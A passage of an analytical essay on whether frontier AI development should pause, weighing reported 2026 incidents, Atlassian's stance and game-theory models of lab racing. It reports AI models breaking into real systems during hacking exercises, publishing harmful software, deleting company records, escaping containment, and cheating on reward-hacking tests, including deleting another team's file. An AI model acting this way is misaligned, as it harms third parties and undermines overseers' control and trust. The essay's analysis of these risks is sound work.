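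OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises, and by September it had found a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

Each model behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, but when Anthropic reran the situation from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking.

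Anthropic at first described the July incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that reading, at least partly. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

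Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, saw the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of containment and thought long-established security practices still determined the outcome. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. If he is right, labs need better-isolated test environments, which they can build without slowing down. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But OpenAI had isolated its test, and its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Better containment would help in both cases, though labs would have to keep improving it as models get better at escaping.

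### From break-ins to severe harm

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. In Anthropic's four cases the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, worked alone and didn't hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything, and says its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also said those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

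The argument for severe harm is about what could happen if much more capable models had the faults seen in these incidents. That possibility deserves attention because results on the UK institute's hardest hacking test rose from zero to 12 in only a few months. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast of this kind. The incidents make it easier to believe that agents might try something similar, but they are much weaker evidence of whether agents would succeed or how much damage they would do.

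Two other findings count against treating the incidents as narrow accidents. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training later developed more serious misalignment, as Faisal notes, so a habit of gaming tests may spread to other behaviour. The UK institute also deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the institute's evaluation found unauthorised actions by agents from both companies. Anthropic's statement that it found no concealment covers only its own four cases.

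The second premise is believable, but it depends on extrapolation. An informed person could accept everything the labs disclosed and still put the chance of catastrophe at well under 1%. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts it above 10%. The incidents are consistent with both estimates, so they can't settle the disagreement.

### Would more time help?

Anthropic's search for incidents gives a concrete reason to think so. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, but the company didn't find out until August. By then it had trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which had caused incidents of their own. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January case. A later search covered roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The investigations took months, and Anthropic built its next models without waiting for the results.

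Time spent on alignment also seems to produce results. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced the biased reasoning in a separate test.

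A sceptic could use the same numbers to argue against a slowdown. The improvement came within months, while Anthropic was developing models at full speed, so perhaps fast development and better alignment go together. Newer models may also be the most useful to study, which is close to Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that 30% is still far too high, and that Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the faults in Mythos 5. Fixing a symptom in the next model is quicker than understanding why it appeared, but it is less reassuring if that model can do more damage.

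Even Amodei expects a delay to help only if labs use it for alignment work, so a slowdown would need some way to check that they do. An obvious place to start would be how labs divide their computing power, which METR didn't get to examine. Without such a check, the third premise is the weakest of the three.

### When would a pause end?

Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that a pause without exit conditions is "merely a deferral". He was responding to Anthropic's June statement, which he treats as a call for a pause. He asks what a pause would be for, what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well people would need to understand the inside of a model, and who would confirm that they did. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible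 pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, but it didn't supply them.

An open-ended halt faces a serious objection if nobody has agreed what would count as success. People who fear AI could always ask for more time, and people who want to resume could say the goal had been met whenever it suited them. A fixed term, such as six months, avoids this problem but may end with nothing solved.

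Better conditions are possible. For example, a lab might have to show that a new model almost always stands down in recreations of the 2026 incidents, and that outside evaluators get the same result with tests the lab hasn't seen. But such a condition works only if the tests are reliable. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 had faults this severe, and the company says that building tests that reliably predict how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

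That problem also weakens the case for carrying on, because labs that can't say what evidence would make it safe to resume can't easily say what makes it safe to continue. Hahn's objection is best read as a demand for a better plan. It has less force against pacing, in which each new model would have to pass an agreed test and there would be no single restart date.

### The case for carrying on

The best recent evidence for optimism comes from the security start-up Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker of its safety tests on December 1. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward hacking test in which 20 models carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

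| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

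The strongest models are at the top of this table, which we wouldn't expect if more capable models were bound to be less aligned. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also suggests that a lab can cut cheating sharply between versions. Someone who thinks competition will solve the problem can add that labs have a commercial motive to fix it, because customers have good reason to prefer an agent that doesn't cheat.

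The results have limits, some of which Faisal sets out. The estimates are uncertain, with an interval for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The test covers ordinary tasks, whereas the summer's break-ins happened in hacking exercises with the safeguards off. If everyday work resembled the test, even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would do so about 8,000 times in a million. The worst scores also matter, because a slowdown is partly about the least careful developers. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, which is relevant to Atlassian because it builds on some open-weight models.

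Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because they lack a real understanding of the physical world and can't reason or plan well enough. On this view, there is no need to stop training them to prevent human-level AI. In 2023 he opposed the six-month pause and said governments should regulate products, not research. In 2024 he compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners that nobody yet knew how to build.

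He makes a good point about engineering, since people made aircraft safe by building them and learning from failures, and could hardly have done so from first principles. But authorities also ground a type of aircraft when it keeps failing for reasons nobody understands, which is closer to pacing development than to continuing as before. His doubts about planning also fit poorly with the 2026 incidents, in which Claude models worked on their tasks for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A system can seriously damage computer networks without having human-level intelligence in every respect, so his argument is stronger against forecasts of human extinction than against a warning about hacking.

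A pause would also delay many of AI's benefits. If more capable AI would speed up medical research, some people would die because treatments came later. Amodei accepts that the benefits are great, which is one reason he opposes a full halt. A pause would have a financial cost too. In July, Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%. A fall in share prices would hurt many people's savings, though it isn't the same as a loss of useful goods and services.

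A slowdown is worth it if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the benefits given up by waiting. As a rough calculation, suppose it delays AI's benefits by a year, and a catastrophe would be as bad as losing a century of those benefits. The slowdown would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the danger could easily believe that a well-used year would do that. If the risk is only one in a thousand to begin with, no slowdown can lower it by that much, so a slowdown would be worth it only if the loss would be far greater, as many people think it would be if the catastrophe were human extinction.

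This favours pacing over a pause. Pacing delays fewer benefits and may remove much of the same risk if labs use the time well. Cannon-Brookes could therefore be right that AI development does not need to halt today but wrong that it does not need to slow down.

### What productivity has to do with it

Cannon-Brookes named productivity as the benefit, and there is some evidence for it in software. METR (2026) found that newer models speed up software developers, which it had not found with early-2025 models.

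Working faster doesn't necessarily produce more value, though. Developers with AI tools may take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI has made them quick. Somebody also has to review the code, test it and decide whether anyone wants it, so a company can write code much faster without improving its products at the same rate.

Whatever their size, these gains come from models that already exist. If developers paused training of stronger models, programmers would keep their current tools and other firms could still adopt them. If review and coordination are now the slow steps, companies could gain a good deal by reorganising work around current models. Atlassian would benefit from that, since it sells software for those steps. These gains are therefore a strong reason to use AI, but a much weaker reason to train its next generation as fast as possible.

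Atlassian's productivity gains have some bearing on whether to pause training. Current models are useful because labs kept improving earlier ones. A pause in early 2025 would have deprived developers of real benefits, and a pause now might do the same, especially if stronger models could also take over reviewing and testing. To argue against a slowdown on productivity grounds, Cannon-Brookes would need to estimate those further gains, and he can't do that from the gains Atlassian already sees.

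## What can a company like Atlassian decide?

Cannon-Brookes's remark that the matter is "out of our hands" is easiest to defend if "our" means Atlassian's. He would then only need to show that one company selling office software can't stop AI development. Whether it can depends on where Atlassian gets its AI and what would happen if it bought less.

### From chips to customers

Rovo depends on several kinds of company, from chipmakers to Atlassian itself, and some have far more power than others over the pace of AI.

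| Link in the chain | Example | What it could do to slow frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | Nvidia | Sell the labs fewer chips, or attach conditions |
| Cloud companies | Google Cloud | Refuse to host the largest training runs |
| Frontier labs | Anthropic, OpenAI | Delay or cancel training runs |
| Deployers | Atlassian | Buy less AI, or buy it from other suppliers |
| Customers | Companies that use Jira | Switch off AI features, or ask for different models |

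A lab can cancel its own training run, and the companies that supply its chips and data centres could prevent one. As a buyer, Atlassian can affect only how much money the labs earn.

Atlassian told shareholders in August 2026 that Jira's coding agent, which turns a task into a proposed code change, runs on frontier models. Customers can also give the task to Anthropic's Claude or the coding tool Cursor, or connect their own models and agents. Anthropic was the first official partner for Atlassian's server that lets outside AI systems work with a customer's Jira and Confluence data. Atlassian's engineers use AI heavily too. In a 2025 interview with Stratechery, Cannon-Brookes listed Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor among their tools and said he had "huge bills".

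Atlassian seems to train models only by fine-tuning open ones, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

Atlassian adds information about the customer. Its Teamwork Graph maps how a company's people, projects, documents and decisions connect, and by August it held more than 200 billion objects and connections across all customers. When an employee asks Rovo a question, the software finds the relevant material in the graph and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. In an example Atlassian made up for shareholders, a model without the graph might report that a project has 12 open tasks, while a model with it could add that three of them are blocking another team's goal and should come first.

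Chip companies in turn depend on Atlassian. Cannon-Brookes told Stratechery that all the big chip companies rely on its software to get their chips out, and Atlassian's August letter mentions "a leading AI chip manufacturer" among the customers that had moved to a larger package. Atlassian could in theory hold up the AI industry by cutting these customers off, but this isn't a serious way to slow AI, and none of the people calling for a slowdown had suggested it. It might cause some chaotic weeks, but the chip companies would move their projects to another tool, and Atlassian would probably have broken its contracts and lost the trust of its other customers.

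Buying less wouldn't do much either. If Atlassian stopped using a lab's models, the lab would have slightly less money to invest, but it would also have some spare computing power to sell to another customer or use for training. On the narrowest reading, Cannon-Brookes is right that Atlassian can't stop AI development.

### What would a pause do to Atlassian?

If the labs stopped training more capable models tomorrow, Atlassian's Rovo could keep running on today's models. The labs could still sell access to them, and nobody could recall the open-weight models Atlassian had downloaded. Atlassian could probably keep fine-tuning those too, since the proposed limits are aimed at the most capable models.

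Atlassian would also have plenty left to improve. It says agents that use the Teamwork Graph answer up to 44% more accurately with 48% fewer *tokens*, the short pieces of text by which labs usually charge for their models. These are the company's own measurements, and "up to" suggests a best case. But such gains don't require a better model, because they come from giving a model better information.

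Cannon-Brookes made much the same point to investors on a call in August, saying "Intelligence is now a commodity" (Johnson, *Atlassian sales surge as Cannon-Brookes makes $356m vote of confidence*). He argued that anyone can buy a capable model, but knowledge of how a particular company works takes decades to build up. If he is right, a pause would freeze the models in his product, which competitors can also buy, while he could keep improving the product's knowledge of each company.

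He was making a sales pitch, though, and better models matter more to Atlassian than his pitch implies. In October the company introduced Rovo Work, a mode for long, multi-step tasks. If an agent had a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it would complete a 100-step task without one about 37% of the time. If a better model cut that chance to 0.1%, it would do so about 90% of the time. People review Rovo Work's plans and results and should catch some of the mistakes, but a more reliable model would make fewer.

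A pause would delay that kind of improvement. It might also make some of Atlassian's promises harder to keep. Cannon-Brookes said in Amsterdam that customers are paying for "the software we will build", according to The News International, and some of that software may depend on models that nobody has trained yet.

Atlassian would lose something in a pause, but it would still have a business and would still decide its own pace. Cannon-Brookes could sign a petition for a pause while promising not to slow Atlassian down.

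### What a deployer does control

A deployer can't set the pace of frontier training, but it does decide:

- which models it buys and which it refuses to offer
- what its AI agents may see and do
- what it demands of the labs that supply it
- what its executives say about AI in public

Atlassian's policy of keeping Chinese models out of production shows how a deployer can use its choice of models. In the interview that Stanciuc reported, Cannon-Brookes said some customers object to Chinese models but not to open models as such. So Atlassian was refusing a whole group of models because of where they came from.

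A deployer could refuse models on safety grounds in the same way. Atlassian could decline to offer any model that cheats more often than a set limit in tests such as Gray Swan's, or use such models only for tasks where cheating would do little harm. It would then pay more or have fewer models to choose from, as presumably happens with the ban on Chinese models.

But Atlassian was following its customers when it excluded Chinese models, and Cannon-Brookes thinks it will be "a very hard long-term choice" for a company to turn down a cheaper model that gives better results "when I know what's in it". He has a point about cost, but it is less clear that anyone knows what is in an open-weight model. A company that has the parameters can run the model on its own machines and test it as much as it likes, but it can't tell from them how the model will behave in untested situations. He also claimed,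 without giving evidence, that many American models are partly trained on Chinese ones and that their makers don't say so. If that were true, it would be hard to exclude Chinese models by looking only at who sells them.

Deployers can also set conditions for the labs, such as prompt reports when a model misbehaves, results from independent tests, or embedded evaluators like those Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. The last condition would matter most for labs that hadn't already promised it. The reports of Cannon-Brookes's October interviews don't mention any such demand by Atlassian. One deployer would have little leverage, but a lab would find it hard to ignore a clause that many large buyers put in their contracts.

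Conditions like these would affect how carefully labs build models more than how fast they build them. They might slow a careless lab that had to fix its problems before it could sell, but a lab that met the conditions could keep training as fast as before. The line printed under Moore's headline, "There's nothing that we can do", therefore understates the influence buyers have over AI when they act together, though that influence falls well short of the power to call a pause.

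A deployer gives up much less by making a public statement than by turning down a model. More than 350,000 organisations use Atlassian's software, so people listen to its chief executive. He could have said that Atlassian would keep building and that he hoped the labs and governments would agree on a slower pace. That probably wouldn't have changed much by itself, but it wouldn't have committed Atlassian to anything, and the decision was entirely his.

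### Name tags for agents

Atlassian has made the most use of its control over what agents may do. On October 6, 2026, the same week as Cannon-Brookes's remarks about a pause, it launched the Agentic Multiplayer Protocol (AMP), a software layer for managing AI agents across its products. Dotson reported that administrators give each agent an identity and decide how much authority it has and where it may use that authority. Each agent appears as a member of the team, with its own profile and a named owner. Its edits to a document should show up in the document's history just as a person's would.

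In February Atlassian had already opened a test version of the Jira feature for assigning work to agents, which also let teams respond to them in comments. After the company's conference in May, the research firm Forrester wrote that "the next AI problem is not intelligence — it is control", and that the rules for managing agents were lagging behind their growing role at work. AMP looks like an answer to that kind of criticism.

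In Gray Swan's tests, an agent deleted another team's file. The protocol could prevent accidents like this by letting an administrator limit the agent to its own team's files. If the deletion happened anyway, a record of the agent's owner would show whom to ask.

AMP would do much less about break-ins like those of the summer. A profile page won't stop an agent that can get around its limits, and a record kept inside Atlassian's software may not show what the agent did elsewhere. AMP manages how existing models behave in an office, but it can't make the next model safer before a lab trains it.

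Atlassian is also giving its agents more freedom while making them easier to track. Jamil Valliani, its head of AI product, told Dotson that sending a request to Rovo Work gives Rovo permission to "unleash itself fully". He also cited an internal Atlassian saying, "Headless software means brainless software", by which he meant that agents working without people aren't much use. The two statements are consistent if people do check the work. But a person who returns after several hours to a finished result has seen much less of how the agent produced it than one who approved each step.

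In 2025 Cannon-Brookes told Stratechery that he didn't believe in "the magic button theory of AI" and that AI's value would come from people working back and forth with it. His example was a Jira feature that splits a large task into smaller ones. The AI proposes a list, the user rejects some items and points to a document it missed, and after a few rounds the user adds the last items. Someone who works like that can reasonably answer for the result. Rovo Work still involves a person at the beginning and the end, but more of the work happens in between.

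### "The accountability is with Mike"

Cannon-Brookes doesn't want employees to blame their mistakes on AI. He told Ang that if Mike uses ChatGPT to do something, then Mike did it, and that accountability "has to be with the end user, ultimately." He objects even when a program records that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made an edit, because "someone did that."

Here he insists that a person is responsible for what AI does, yet in Amsterdam he said that AI development was not in "our hands". These are compatible if "our hands" means Atlassian's. Cannon-Brookes can be responsible for what Atlassian does with a model without being responsible for how fast other companies train frontier models, just as a lorry driver is responsible for how she drives even though she has no say in how powerful next year's lorries will be.

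There is a problem if "our" includes the labs. Cannon-Brookes rejects "the AI did it" because a person chose to use the tool and could have checked the result. The people who run a lab also choose when to start a training run and whether to release the resulting model. If one of them said that competition had made the decision, it would sound a lot like an employee saying that Codex made the edit. By Cannon-Brookes's own rule, the answer should be that a person made the decision.

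A defender could reply that a lab is under more pressure than an employee. An employee can easily check a chart before sending it out, while a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals and leave the world no safer. This is a fair reply and may excuse a lab for not stopping alone. But the lab still has a choice, even under heavy pressure, so the pressure doesn't excuse it from seeking an agreement to stop together with its rivals.

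A problem with the rule is that it puts final responsibility on the person who knows least about the model. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy up a database, gives sensible instructions, and approves a sensible plan, but the agent deletes customer records because of a flaw that arose in training. Perhaps the employee should have kept a backup. But the administrator decided what the agent could delete, Atlassian built the controls and chose which models to offer, and the lab trained and tested the model. They all had more chance than the employee to prevent this kind of failure.

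A better rule would hold people responsible for what they can control. Users would answer for what they ask and what they could reasonably check, administrators for permissions, deployers for the models and safeguards they sell, and labs for how they train and test. Cannon-Brookes might accept this, since "ultimately" leaves some room for others to share the blame, and he was talking about office work rather than proposing a law. His version also has a practical advantage. If everyone involved is a little responsible, each can easily assume that somebody else has checked. Naming one owner avoids that, though it also benefits Atlassian, because the owner is normally its customer.

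The better rule also fits his statement about AI development more closely. Atlassian has almost no control over the pace of frontier training, so it bears almost no responsibility for it. But it has a good deal of control over which models reach its customers and what those models can do once deployed, so it can't disclaim responsibility for either.

### What Atlassian has at stake

Atlassian has spent 2026 trying to show that AI will help its business. In March it cut 1,600 jobs to pay for both AI and more selling to large companies, and Cannon-Brookes told staff that the company needed a different mix of skills. A few months earlier he had told Stratechery that if software cost half as much to write, competition would lead companies to make better software with the same number of people. By the time he spoke in Amsterdam, many people had already lost their jobs because of his company's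 bet on AI. The cuts don't refute his argument, because it was about the whole economy over a longer period and Atlassian may hire again.

Investors were less sure of the bet. For much of the year they feared that AI would let companies build their own tools and stop paying for software such as Jira. Atlassian's shares had fallen 32% since January when it reported its results on August 6, according to Dina (2026), in *Atlassian defies the 'SaaSpocalypse' with a 39% surge*. Quarterly revenue had risen 28% to $1.77 billion, and the company made an operating profit of $211 million, compared with a loss of $28 million a year earlier. The shares jumped by as much as 39% after hours, which would still have left them about 5% below where they started the year.

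Cannon-Brookes said he would buy up to $250 million of Atlassian's shares. That was at most about 3% of his wealth, which Johnson puts at $8.4 billion, but Cannon-Brookes and his co-founder had also kept a large part of the company since its early days. A lot of his own money therefore depended on AI being good for Atlassian.

The rebound didn't settle the matter. On November 5, a few weeks after his remarks, Atlassian reported 24% revenue growth but forecast only about 13.75% for the full financial year. The shares fell 17.6%, according to the headline of FinancialContent's *Atlassian’s (NASDAQ:TEAM) Q3 CY2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026) attributes the fall to the forecast, which was low partly because customers are giving up an older product that they run on their own servers, a different problem from AI replacing Jira.

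A pause on more capable AI models might suit Atlassian rather well commercially. Fear that AI would become good enough to replace its software hurt its shares, and a pause would put off that danger while letting Atlassian keep selling features built on today's models. Atlassian also has a reason to oppose a pause, because AI features may be helping its sales. It says that customers who adopt Rovo increase their spending more than twice as fast as those who don't, though some of them were probably growing faster anyway.

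Cannon-Brookes had a motive to sound confident about AI in public, whether or not a pause would have helped his company. A software executive who called for a pause in 2026 could easily have sounded frightened of AI, and investors were already worried about that.

Cannon-Brookes was already optimistic about AI before Atlassian's share price fell. In the 2025 interview he called the company "massive AI optimists" and said AI was the best thing to happen to the business in 25 years. He thought it was a large net benefit to society and that people noticed the harms more because they were easier to put in a spreadsheet. This suggests that his optimism in October was sincere and not invented to calm investors. But the harm he discussed in the interview was job losses, and AI agents had not yet broken into other companies' systems. The reports of what he said in Amsterdam don't make clear whether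 those incidents changed his mind at all.

None of this makes his claims false, but it is a reason to check them before relying on them. Readers don't have to take his word that Atlassian can't control the pace of AI, because they can easily check that the company trains no frontier models.

His reported view that a pause is probably unnecessary is harder to check, because it depends on how dangerous the next models will be, which can't be learned from Atlassian's results. Cannon-Brookes knows a great deal about what AI can do for an office, but running a software company doesn't make someone an expert on how dangerous AI will be. His stake in the question of a pause is a good reason to give little weight to his opinion alone and to look at the evidence instead.

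## Does competition between companies rule out a slowdown?

The heads of two frontier labs have come close to saying "it's out of our hands" about their own companies. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", so that society could get AI right. Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." In another session, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in. But both men said they couldn't do it alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Hassabis thought a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said an "enforceable agreement" was very hard to get.

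If they are right, Cannon-Brookes's remark applies well beyond Atlassian. A lab can cancel a training run, but it may then lose customers, staff and investment to a rival that doesn't. On this view, no lab can risk slowing down, even if its chief executive would prefer to.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In July Axios called the labs' position a classic *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose there are only two labs, and each must either slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting everything that lab cares about.

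| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so Lab A races, and Lab B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed. More trust wouldn't help, because Lab A would race even if it were certain that Lab B would slow.

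A penalty for racing would help. If each lab loses 2 whenever it races, racing alone is worth 2, less than the 3 for slowing together, and racing against a racing rival is worth −1, less than the 0 for slowing alone. Any penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice in both cases, because racing was better by only 1. The penalty might be a fine, or large customers could impose one by leaving a lab that broke its word. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, similarly says that pacing needs collective action by the labs together with government measures that "shift incentives".

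Labs also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose Lab B will slow down for as long as Lab A does, but will race forever if Lab A cheats. By cheating, Lab A gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Lab A does better by keeping its word if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. The threat of retaliation only works if Lab B can detect the cheating and the later rounds still matter. A lab that thought one burst of racing would give it a permanent lead, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, would have little reason to fear retaliation.

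### When slowing can pay

With different numbers, the labs' problem changes.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Lab A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Lab A now does best to slow if Lab B slows, getting 4 instead of 3, but it still does better to race if Lab B races. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects Lab B to do.

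Let p be the probability that Lab B slows. On average, Lab A gets 4p by slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, by racing. Slowing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds. If p is 60%, Lab A expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If p is 70%, it expects 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing, so it slows.

In a stag hunt, both labs would rather slow down together, and they can do so without the threat of punishment if each is confident enough that the other will too. Without that confidence, they will race. An observer who saw two labs racing couldn't tell whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt where they didn't trust each other enough.

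### Which game are the labs in?

The Davos remarks fit either game, since slowing together beats racing together in both. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure its rivals were slowing down. Hassabis's "I think so" suggests that he would join them, though a lab that planned to cheat would give the same answer. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki sounded like someone in a stag hunt. He wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

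Whether competition rules out a slowdown depends heavily on how labs count the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, both labs suffer an additional expected loss of 10 from an AI disaster if either races. Racing alone is now worth −6 to Lab A, less than the 3 it gets if both slow. If Lab B races, Lab A gets −9 by racing and −10 by slowing, so it still races. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and Lab A should slow if it thinks the chance that Lab B will slow is above 10%. For any shared loss D greater than 1, that threshold is 1/D.

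*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that competitors will race however bad a catastrophe would be, because a loss that would hit everyone does not affect each competitor's choice. In the example, this is true if Lab B is certain to race, because Lab A then suffers the loss of 10 whatever it does. But if Lab B might slow down, Lab A's own choice could cause the disaster, so the loss does affect its decision. The argument therefore depends on each lab being almost sure that the other will race. That may be a reasonable expectation when the winner gains a great deal, but it could change.

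*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether firms that care only about profit could pace AI development without government intervention. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete halt to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

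They found that the firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, only pacing is stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by abandoning it alone. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt, so firms in identical circumstances might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they developed AI only as fast as safety research. If the yearly risk from racing is constant, the firms do better by pacing together once that risk is above about 10%. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction works out at a little over 1% a year, which in this example is too low to make a firm slow down for the sake of its profits. But disasters that would ruin AI companies without killing everyone may be much more likely, and the people who run labs presumably value their own lives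 too. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing gets easier to sustain if firms take any of the harm to society into account.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the examples above, the payoff of 4 for racing alone may be too high, and Lab A's choice partly determines how likely Lab B is to slow down.

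### Rivalry and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to explain why some races are more dangerous than others. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

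Every team also has the same level of *enmity* towards the others, meaning how much it minds another team succeeding. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, the width of the range of possible capabilities. Beating a rival is worth s times the enmity e. But the team also takes an extra risk in the 1/n of cases, where n is the number of teams, that it would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

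With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, competition alone doesn't force teams to cut corners. Two mildly hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities take every precaution, while five bitter rivals take very few. These results aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity between AI labs on a scale from 0 to 1.

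Jacob Coxon described a distrust of rivals at Anthropic. In the model, this distrust would work much like enmity, because it makes losing look worse and so justifies taking more risks to win. The distrust may be well founded, but if every lab distrusts the others, they all become less careful.

The last column of the table counts against making labs more open. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increases when labs know how capable the others are, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. On this evidence, the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed might do harm if rivals learned from their findings how close they were.

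Later work is less pessimistic about openness. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may race harder when they learn that they are close. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

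The two models give different results largely because they treat timing differently. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and can't react if another team cheats, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment. The second model is closer to the situation of real labs, which train new AI systems all the time and can respond to one another. Its results support letting outsiders check what labs are building before release.

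### What OpenAI stopped

In the prisoner's dilemma above, no lab ever slows down alone. OpenAI did so twice in three months.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored this access fairly quickly, with more restrictions. On August 7 it decided that Astra, its next model, might have reached the level of hacking ability its own safety rules call "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as possibly the first time a frontier lab had publicly held back a model because of its hacking risk.

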